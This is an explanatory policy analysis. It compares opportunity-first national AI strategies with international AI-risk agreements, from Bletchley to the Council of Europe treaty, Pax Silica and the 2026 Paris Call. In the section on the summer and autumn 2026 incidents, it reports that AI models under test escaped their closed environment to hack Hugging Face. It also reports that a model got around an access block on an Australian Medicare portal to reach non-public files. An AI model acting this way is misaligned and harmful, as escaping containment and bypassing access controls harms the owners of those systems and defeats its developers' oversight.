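# Can national AI strategies that put opportunity first fit with international frameworks for reducing AI risk?

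## What national AI strategies and international risk frameworks are

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence. It sets out the government's aims, the money it will spend, the institutions that will do the work and the laws it intends to pass. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 is an example. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an analysis published in Lawfare, notes that the plan deals with some risks of AI but also has a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

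An opportunity-led strategy is a national AI strategy whose main targets are growth, adoption, investment or jobs, even if it also addresses safety. One example is the United Kingdom's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in early 2025 while it continued to delay a promised AI law. Governments with such plans often take a light-touch approach, which means relying on existing laws and voluntary guidance instead of new AI legislation. But a government can seek investment in data centres and pass an AI act in the same year.

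A risk framework is an international agreement, declaration, reporting scheme or body meant to reduce harm from AI. Some frameworks require very little. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". A government can adopt any growth plan it likes and still cooperate with a panel like that. Other frameworks call for testing, reports of serious incidents, or oversight of the most capable models. Whether a growth plan fits with those depends on exactly what the government has promised at home and abroad.

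Most of these demands concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models they cover change as the technology advances. In July 2026, the frontier models at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. By September, the company had released GPT-6 Astra. A rule that names particular models therefore becomes outdated within months, and a rule that covers only released models misses some of the strongest ones. Few countries are developer states, whose companies build frontier AI. The United States is the leading one. Others, such as Australia, are buyer states, which mainly use models built elsewhere.

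An AI safety institute is a government body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in early 2023 with £100 million in funding. The United States launched its own that November, and Japan, Canada and South Korea said they would follow. Australia's newer institute monitors, tests and analyses new models, according to The Straits Times article *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

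### Declarations and treaties

A political declaration is a statement that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty, whereas a treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. Signing a treaty mostly signals an intention to ratify. Nearly everything governments have agreed about frontier AI so far has been in political declarations. The main exception in the wider field is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which the United States signed in autumn 2024 after seeking exemptions for private companies.

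Whether a text is legally binding is a poor guide to how much it demands. Negotiators can add so many exemptions to a treaty that it requires little, and they can make a declaration detailed because no court will enforce it. A declaration can also include parties that could never join a treaty, such as companies. On 9 November 2026 France hosted the signing of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish news report, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and several civil society groups.

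Governments nonetheless treat these signatures as having consequences. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part in the Paris meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, according to the Paraguayan outlet ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). None of those four countries was among the first signatories. If a declaration had no effect at all, governments would have little reason to attend the meeting and not sign.

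### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The series of AI summits began with a focus on safety. In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participants discussed severe and even existential risks from advanced models. The AI Seoul Summit continued the discussion in May 2024, and later that year the United States announced an international network of safety institutes.

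France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, departed from the earlier summits. President Emmanuel Macron called for "innovation and acceleration", and US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Fuelle and Lang (2025) report in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, a commentary for the Atlantic Council think tank, that the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement. They also report that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days later, and that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

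The British and American institutes changed their work along with their names, though both kept a role in testing. The British institute, which had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one took on the task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of US technology. The new names can also be read as branding, as Kraus concedes for the British case.

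India hosted the next meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The title no longer mentioned safety, but officials and researchers were still discussing it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session that same month in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed an international safety report with Singapore's digital minister and the head of the British institute. Bengio described the rapid rise of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches, as a notable change since 2025.

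### The G7 statement on AI for prosperity

The clearest example of the new emphasis is the Statement on AI for Prosperity, which leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, issued at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, on 17 June 2025. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "safe" appears only once, in the name of a 2024 action plan.

The G7 (2025) leaders' commitments were mostly about adopting AI. They launched a challenge to bring AI into public services, a roadmap to help small and medium-sized businesses use it, a plan for its energy needs, and partnerships with developing countries. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) counts 47% of all the commitments in that summit's declarations as digital.

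Kraus sees the statement as part of a larger shift in the G7's attitude to AI. He argues that the group was enthusiastic from 2016, grew cautious after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and was enthusiastic again by 2025. During the cautious period, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that includes testing for biological threats. The 2025 statement lists strained power grids and exclusion from the technology as concerns but does not mention AI-assisted biological weapons or deepfake fraud.

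Kraus names four causes: the Trump administration, rivalry with China, lobbying, and the fact that AI had begun to make money and do useful work. He does not blame only Washington, noting that France was already resisting EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. At the time, a former French digital minister who had co-founded the AI company Mistral was warning that compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus also lists work that continued, such as joint testing by the safety institutes, but considers it increasingly the exception. He feared that governments that neglected cooperation would later have to improvise it under pressure.

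Others judged the same summit more favorably. The Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, in *G7 leaders reaffirm support for responsible AI deployment*, saw leaders "balancing economic opportunity with ethical stewardship and energy sustainability". CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* described the summit's technology pledges as a move from broad declarations to "more concrete action". Fuelle and Lang had a more mixed view. They regretted the loss of momentum on risk but thought adoption itself gave governments a reason to test models, since businesses want certainty and will not build on systems they cannot trust.

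In the 2025 Kananaskis statement, the leaders committed to respecting human rights and privacy when they bring AI into government. They also promised to raise awareness of the scheme under which developers report on how they follow the Hiroshima code. But they valued the code chiefly as a way to give customers confidence, whereas in 2023 it was a way to restrain developers. They cancelled no earlier promises and made no new ones about dangerous models. The statement is therefore weak evidence that growth and risk reduction conflict, but decent evidence that the leaders neglected risk reduction.

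Counting words is an unreliable way to judge leaders' concern about AI risk. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), from the next summit, in Évian, France, contains "safety" only in the phrase "social safety nets". But in it the leaders asked finance ministers to examine the risks of frontier models and the group's cyber experts to share more information about them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, joined a working session on the last day. Bitter reports that the leaders agreed there on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. Financial Express reported in *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* that Macron, the host, who had spoken for acceleration 16 months earlier, now called regulation "imperative".

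### The incidents of summer and autumn 2026

The Évian summit closed on 17 June 2026. The next day an OpenAI model got into an Australian government system without permission, and nobody in Australia knew for twelve weeks.

The public first learned of a different case in July, when the AI platform Hugging Face, a large online store of models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agent was its own. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had been testing the hacking skills of several models in a closed environment with limited internet access. According to the company, the models found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, without any person telling them to, because they expected to find help there with the test. Hugging Face had already suspected a frontier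 developer because the attack was so skilled.

OpenAI began searching its records for similar behaviour and found the Australian case in August. In New York on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an internal OpenAI model had been researching public spending on medicines (*Press conference*, 2026). When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the model found a way around the block and reached files that were not public. OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. The email took more than a week to reach the minister. OpenAI told ITPro that the activity took place "during an internal evaluation" and conceded that its models had done things it did not intend (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*).

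Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics, that investigators had found no sign that the agent reached anyone's personal records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Still, it was possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the hack.

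Two features of these cases matter more than the damage for how national plans relate to international frameworks. First, both happened while a developer was testing its models. Most risk frameworks call for testing, so it now matters how securely developers test and whom they tell when a test goes wrong. Second, Australia could not have protected itself by choosing AI products more carefully, because the intruder was an internal model in an American company's experiment. A country that buys AI from abroad can address that kind of risk through its own cyber defences, laws that bind foreign developers, or agreements with other countries. A plan for domestic adoption includes none of these measures unless its drafters add them.

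Australia's government faced this tension directly. Albanese had been courting AI investment and had met technology leaders in California days before he described the breach. At the press conference, he still spoke of "enormous economic opportunity" alongside guardrails, and he linked the incident to an AI standards law his government was already preparing. That week, Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in supporting the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an initiative of Finland and Norway.

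Google, Anthropic and Meta confirmed in September that they had also failed to contain models under test, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month, reports these events alongside President Donald Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax". Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at that Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the same week, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems.

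By November, "safety" was back in the title of an international text, the Paris Call. Its signatories wrote that they wanted to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which is close to what Fuelle and Lang had argued the year before, and they did not present the text as a retreat from growth. Whether safety and growth support each other depends on particular duties and policies, so a preamble is not enough to show that they do.

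### The order of the assessment

An assessor starts by listing what each framework requires of a government, noting whether each requirement is law or a political promise and whether it falls on the state or on companies. Assessors who start with the national plan instead will tend to judge its tone, and the two G7 statements show how misleading tone can be.

The assessor then compares how much money, staff and legal power the plan gives to growth with how much it gives to the tasks on the list. A gap does not prove a conflict, because the government may have left a task unfunded and could fix that without giving up any growth target. A conflict exists only where carrying out a growth policy would stop the government from doing a task on the list, so the assessor has to check each policy separately.

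The last item is the record of what governments chose. Some governments sign international frameworks and then provide little, while others refuse to sign but still run a capable testing institute, so a list of signatures misrepresents both groups.

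## What existing international agreements require of a government

By late 2026, alongside the Council of Europe's binding treaty, governments had created many AI declarations, voluntary reporting schemes, and bodies that study or discuss the technology. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends this scattered arrangement on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for a single global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that when several bodies overlap, the others can keep working if one fails. The drawback is that a government can belong to most of these bodies and still have very few obligations.

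After the Australian break-in of June 2026, none of the agreements required OpenAI, or the United States as its home state, to warn Australia before September.

### The four summit declarations

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks, gather evidence on them and develop domestic policies, which they accepted would differ between countries. A signatory could meet these commitments without passing a law, funding an institute or testing a model, as long as it kept talking to the others.

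The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, according to a statement by Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group that welcomed it. Their leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and to link them with one another. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement, which New Zealand joined but China did not.

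The ministers' statement contains the most specific promise of the summit series, which concerns capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or talks between states). The ministers said they would identify the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The statement that closed the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds. Its signatories commended the earlier meetings and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. They also promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. Leaving out the thresholds did not strictly break a promise, because the ministers in Seoul had spoken only of an ambition. No person or body was responsible for pointing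 out that the thresholds were missing.

The Paris statement nonetheless drew far more signatures than the Seoul texts. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed, including China, India and Japan but not the United States or Britain. The Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) list also includes Australia, Singapore and New Zealand. A text that requires less is easier to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how seriously governments took the risks.

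The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 continued in this direction, dealing largely with access to AI and the skills to use it. The cooperation it proposed on trustworthy AI was voluntary. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* cites the declaration as evidence that developing countries want training in programming and engineering. A government with an opportunity-led strategy would probably be doing much of what the declaration covers anyway.

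### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is open to the Council's members, the EU and eleven other states that helped negotiate it, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. Singapore and New Zealand did not help negotiate it and would need an invitation to join.

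The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty's duties bind a signatory only once it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. Until then, a signatory owes only the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty enters into force roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. An assessor can find the dates of a country's ratification and the treaty's entry into force on the list kept by the Council's treaty office.

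A party to the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI systems. It may do so through legislation, but the text also accepts "administrative or other measures", so a government with a light-touch approach can try to comply using laws it already has. Some of the duties are specific all the same:

- The state needs a process for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, and it has to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.
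- People whose rights an AI system has significantly affected must be able to get information about the system and complain to a competent authority.
- At least one body must oversee compliance. It has to be independent, and it needs enough powers, expertise and money to do the work.

A plan that funds only AI adoption is most likely to fall short on the requirement for an oversight body. A government can claim, perhaps correctly, that its privacy and consumer laws already cover AI, but it will find it harder to claim that an existing regulator has the staff to supervise AI if nobody has budgeted for them.

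The treaty has wide exemptions. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or address the risks they pose in another way. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

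The research exemption matters more now than when negotiators wrote it, because OpenAI's models have since broken into outside systems during tests. A test in which a model breaks into another government's computers might well fall under the exception, and the treaty would then apply. However, interference with anyone's rights is harder to show in the Australian case because apparently no personal data was breached. Even if the treaty did apply, it sets no deadline for telling the affected country.

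Enforcement relies on reports and discussion. A state must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about the convention, they must resolve the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention imposes no fines, and the European Court of Human Rights does not hear complaints under it.

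### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. By then they had 47 adherents, including the EU and several governments outside the organisation. The principles are a recommendation, which has no legal force but which adherents treat as a political commitment. An OECD committee periodically reviews how governments have carried it out, and a government that has done badly can expect some embarrassment but no penalty.

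Half of the OECD principles are values for trustworthy AI, including safety, transparency and accountability. The other half are five tasks for governments: investing in research, building up data and computing for AI, creating policies under which trustworthy AI can develop, preparing workers, and cooperating internationally. A growth plan could cover most of these tasks without any new safety work. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), describes the country's approach to AI development as "non-regulatory" and its strategy as aligned with the OECD principles. These two descriptions are compatible, so alignment with the principles is poor evidence that a government has done anything about frontier AI.

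The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the reporting scheme that grew out of it are aimed at developers. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they find and reduce the risks of their models, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Companies that don't take part face no penalty. Governments outside the G7 can join a Friends Group that supports the process.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) commended a revised version of the scheme and reported that many more companies were taking part. They also planned talks with the OECD and the AI safety institutes on making risk assessments easier to compare. Unlike the leaders' statement from the year before, their declaration mentions that people could misuse AI to develop chemical and biological capabilities. The ministers promised to tackle such risks with "a pro-innovation approach".

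None of this obliges a G7 government to make its developers report. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their own texts three weeks later (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The scheme can continue without their attention, since the OECD and the companies do the work. But a voluntary scheme depends partly on companies believing that governments care whether they take part.

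### The United Nations bodies

A 2025 General Assembly resolution created both the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither adds to the obligations states already have as UN members. The panel's experts come from all five UN regions and do not represent their governments. All 193 member states may attend the Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

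The panel, chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter their users and severe mental health harm. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. A government can therefore ignore the report without breaching any agreement, but it can no longer easily claim that it was not warned of these risks.

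The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which here means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Tanner and her co-authors treat the split as an open question about priorities. The split also suggests that interest in opportunity extends well beyond the few rich countries that publish opportunity-led strategies, because many governments at the Dialogue represent countries that have hardly any AI industry and want one.

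The panel has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among officials and experts in which one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

China has meanwhile started its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Speakers at the same discussion saw few clear commitments in the agreement and noted that no Western country had joined. The organization focuses more on spreading AI than on reducing its risks.

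### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped the word "safety" from their names.

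The network's members joined on the basis of a shared mission statement rather than a treaty, and they can leave or stop participating whenever they like. In practice, though, membership requires more of a government than most of the declarations do. The network runs joint tests, including tests of AI agents, and a government can contribute only if it employs people who know how to test a model.

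The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model. Each institute depends on agreements with companies or on its own country's laws, and decides what to share with the others. This leaves a gap in independent evaluation, meaning tests by people who do not work for a model's developer but have enough access to assess the model's risks. Participants in the July discussion generally agreed that the world needed more evaluators than the institutes could provide. They also complained that outsiders could see little of how frontier developers reduce risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. No existing agreement requires a government to close this gap.

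### Promises that companies made

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to state in it what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

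This promise by developers is stricter than any that governments made to one another in the summit declarations. But Britain and South Korea, which announced the commitments, took on no duty to check that companies kept them. Several companies had not published a framework when the Paris summit opened, and they faced no penalty. The companies also agreed to "work toward information sharing", but they set no deadline for doing so and did not agree to notify a government if a model had entered its systems.

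Companies made the Seoul Commitments, so an assessor who lists them among a country's obligations credits its government with work it never promised to do. They become a matter for the state only if it turns them into law, as the EU did in part when its AI Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. When governments and companies sign a text together, the reader has to check who is making each promise. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that both Canada and the Canadian developer Cohere signed one such text, the Paris Call of November 2026.

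### The Évian summit and the "trusted partners" idea

At their meeting in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, according to Macron's closing remarks as published by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The most detailed AI promises concerned children. The leaders wanted services to be safe by design and chatbots to suit the user's age, and they agreed to coordinate action against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

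The G7 leaders asked their officials for studies of frontier models, including their effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. The request amounts to a political promise. Other governments can check whether the officials deliver the studies, but have no remedy if they don't.

The "trusted partners" idea was a response to an American restriction. The week before the summit, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its advanced models, citing national security. One of those models, Mythos, finds flaws in software, so it can help people defend computer systems or attack them. The leaders discussed a scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restriction, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences.

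The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told leaders and technology executives at a G7 lunch that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides. She also praised American moves to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

The leaders discussed the scheme but did not adopt it, so it places no duty on anyone. If it goes ahead, it will differ from the agreements described so far, because a government left outside would lose something it wants. The US government would in practice decide who qualified, and the leaders left the conditions open. It could ask partners for secure data centres and careful testing, which would make the scheme a kind of risk framework. It could also ask them not to regulate American companies.

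### The AI Opportunity Partnership

Eight days after Évian, the United States gathered signatures for a text with a very different emphasis, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. It came out of a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026 for Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

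*Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about a page long. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They plan joint research on energy and chips, and they will explore exporting AI technology together. They also want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders and for companies to build data centres. The statement uses soft verbs throughout: "aim", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend". It sets up no body to check on progress and attaches no consequences to inaction.

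Thirty-five countries and regions signed, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The US State Department released the full list on 26 June, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) notes. Besides the United States and Japan, the signatories include:

- India, according to Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026);
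- Italy, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*;
- Estonia, according to Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026);
- Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

Press reports often confuse the Opportunity statement with the Pax Silica Declaration, a separate text about supply chains. Seven countries, including Australia, Singapore and Britain, signed the Declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology policy think tank ITIF. The Declaration is not binding either, as Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information stated in *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the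 Pax Silica Summit* (2025). A country can sign one text without the other, as Bahrain did when it signed the Opportunity statement without being a member of Pax Silica.

New Zealand's papers show that it was invited on 16 June to attend the Washington summit as an observer, on condition that it endorsed the statement. Officials sent ministers their advice on 23 June and asked for a decision the next day. They judged the text "broadly consistent with New Zealand policy" and recommended endorsing it. One attraction was the chance to talk to American officials and companies about access to frontier models. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade briefing, officials also warned that any further involvement would probably take staff away from other work.

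The table sets the agreements side by side.

| Agreement or body | Who may join | Legal force | What a government has to do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Invited states; 28 and the EU endorsed it | Political declaration | Share evidence on risks and develop its own policies | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement (2024) | Invited states; 10 and the EU signed the first, 27 and the EU the second | Political declarations | Support AI safety institutes; help propose risk thresholds | Nobody | Nothing |
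| Paris summit statement (2025) | Summit participants; 61 countries by one count | Political declaration | Continue work on transparency and reliable information | Nobody | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Summit participants | Political declaration | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Nobody | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Council members, the EU and 11 other negotiating states; others by invitation | Treaty; binds states that ratify, once in force | Manage risks, provide remedies, fund independent oversight, report | Conference of the parties; a national oversight body | Negotiation between parties; no fines |
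| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD members and other willing governments | Non-binding recommendation | Invest, prepare workers, make policy for trustworthy AI, cooperate | An OECD committee | Peer pressure |
| Hiroshima reporting scheme | Developers report; governments can join the Friends Group | Voluntary | Nothing, beyond encouraging companies to report | The OECD publishes answers without auditing them | Nothing |
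| UN scientific panel | 40 appointed experts | UN resolution; no duties on states | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | UN resolution; no duties on states | Nothing; may attend and submit views | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Governments the members accept | Mission statement | Contribute testing staff and share findings | The members, informally | Nothing formal |
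| Évian statements (2026) | G7 members; partner countries backed some texts | Political declarations | Have officials assess frontier models; coordinate on child safety | No formal body | Nothing |
| AI Opportunity Partnership (2026) | Governments the United States invites; 35 signed | Political declaration | Support pro-innovation policy; explore joint research, exports and investment | Nobody | Nothing formal |

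### Whether a state can honour both kinds of text

On their wording alone, a government can comply with both the Council of Europe treaty and the Opportunity statement signed in Washington. Japan has signed both. If it ratified the treaty and gave an independent body the money and powers to oversee AI, it would break no promise in the statement, because the signatories named no law that they would repeal or avoid passing. They said they wanted a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people could build "secure and trusted" AI, and an oversight body could help make AI secure and trusted.

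A ban would be harder to reconcile with an opportunity-first strategy. If a party to the treaty imposed a moratorium on some use of AI, companies there could no longer "test, deploy, and scale" systems for that use, which the Opportunity signatories hope to encourage. Even then, the moratorium would conflict with one of their aims but would not breach a duty. The treaty requires a state only to consider a moratorium.

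Governments evidently think opportunity-first strategies are compatible with frameworks for reducing AI risk, since many have signed texts of both kinds. Italy, India, Japan, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the 2025 Paris statement and the Opportunity statement. Bahrain signed the Opportunity statement in June 2026 and the Paris Call in November. Finland, Norway and Germany belong to Pax Silica, and all three backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The EU already had its AI Act in place when it joined Pax Silica (European Commission, 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*). This is only modest evidence, because a government can sign two conflicting texts if it does not expect to act on either.

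The texts also overlap. Kerry and his co-authors observe that nearly every statement on AI governance pairs the technology's benefits with its risks. The signatories of the Paris Call, a text about safety and security, describe AI and its adoption as "unprecedented drivers" of progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

A government that signed the Opportunity statement is legally free to pass a new AI law, but it might delay one if it depends on access to American frontier models. Helberg told the Washington summit that the future of AI would depend on who builds first and not on who regulates first, according to Business Standard. MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to growth "over strict regulations", which goes further than the wording does. If American officials read it that way, they may think a signatory that passes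 a new AI law has changed its position. They would have no legal grounds to complain, but they control access to the models. At the July discussion, participants said that many signatories wanted reassurance that this access would continue, and New Zealand's officials had the same concern. No source reports that Washington has threatened to restrict access, so for now the risk is a reason to watch how the partnership develops.

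Pax Silica also includes some practical measures that most of the risk frameworks lack. The State Department has offered grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up and track shipments, starting in Panama. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a way to show continuously where advanced American chips are and who is using them, Middle East AI News reports. That would be a form of verification, which means checking that a state or company does what it has promised. It is meant to enforce American rules on chips and would not show whether anyone had tested a model for safety. But if governments agreed, they could later use the same tracking records to check promises about AI training.

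A newer text may clarify the partnership's effect on regulation. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another on the security and resilience of what the signatories call super intelligence. If the policy group drafts specific recommendations, such as limits on testing requirements, a government could for the first time have to choose directly between the two kinds of text. Officials from Australia, Singapore and Britain, which signed the declaration and helped found the institutes' network, could raise the problem while the group is still drafting.

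## What the proposals of autumn 2026 would add

Between September and November 2026, political leaders proposed four ways to close some of the gaps in the existing agreements. The leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a new international institution. Canada's prime minister suggested a "technology stability" board. The UN Secretary-General asked governments for a shared framework for managing AI risk, and President Macron gathered states and companies to sign the Paris Call. None of these proposals is legally binding. Governments would need legislation to carry them out, and an assessor can compare that legislation with what a national plan already promises.

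### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN in New York on 21 September. The signatories begin with what AI could do for science and the economy. They then say they are acting now because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission.

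The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company cannot place itself under a legal duty. To make testing compulsory in law, the signatories will have to pass the laws themselves. If they only want each developer to require testing under its own rules, they are asking for little more than companies promised in Seoul in 2024.

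Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". This access could matter most to buyer states, because a country with no AI safety institute could rely on another institute's tests instead of the developer's word.

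The demand that drew the most attention is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the proposal's wording does not go that far. The atomic agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, whereas an institution that "enables" verification might only publish test methods for national institutes to use. Kerry and his co-authors object that AI changes too quickly for such an agency. Their objection is weaker against the convening role, since governments can hold an urgent meeting without a detailed rulebook. Governments do need to agree beforehand on what triggers a meeting, and the thresholds that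 ministers promised in Seoul never appeared.

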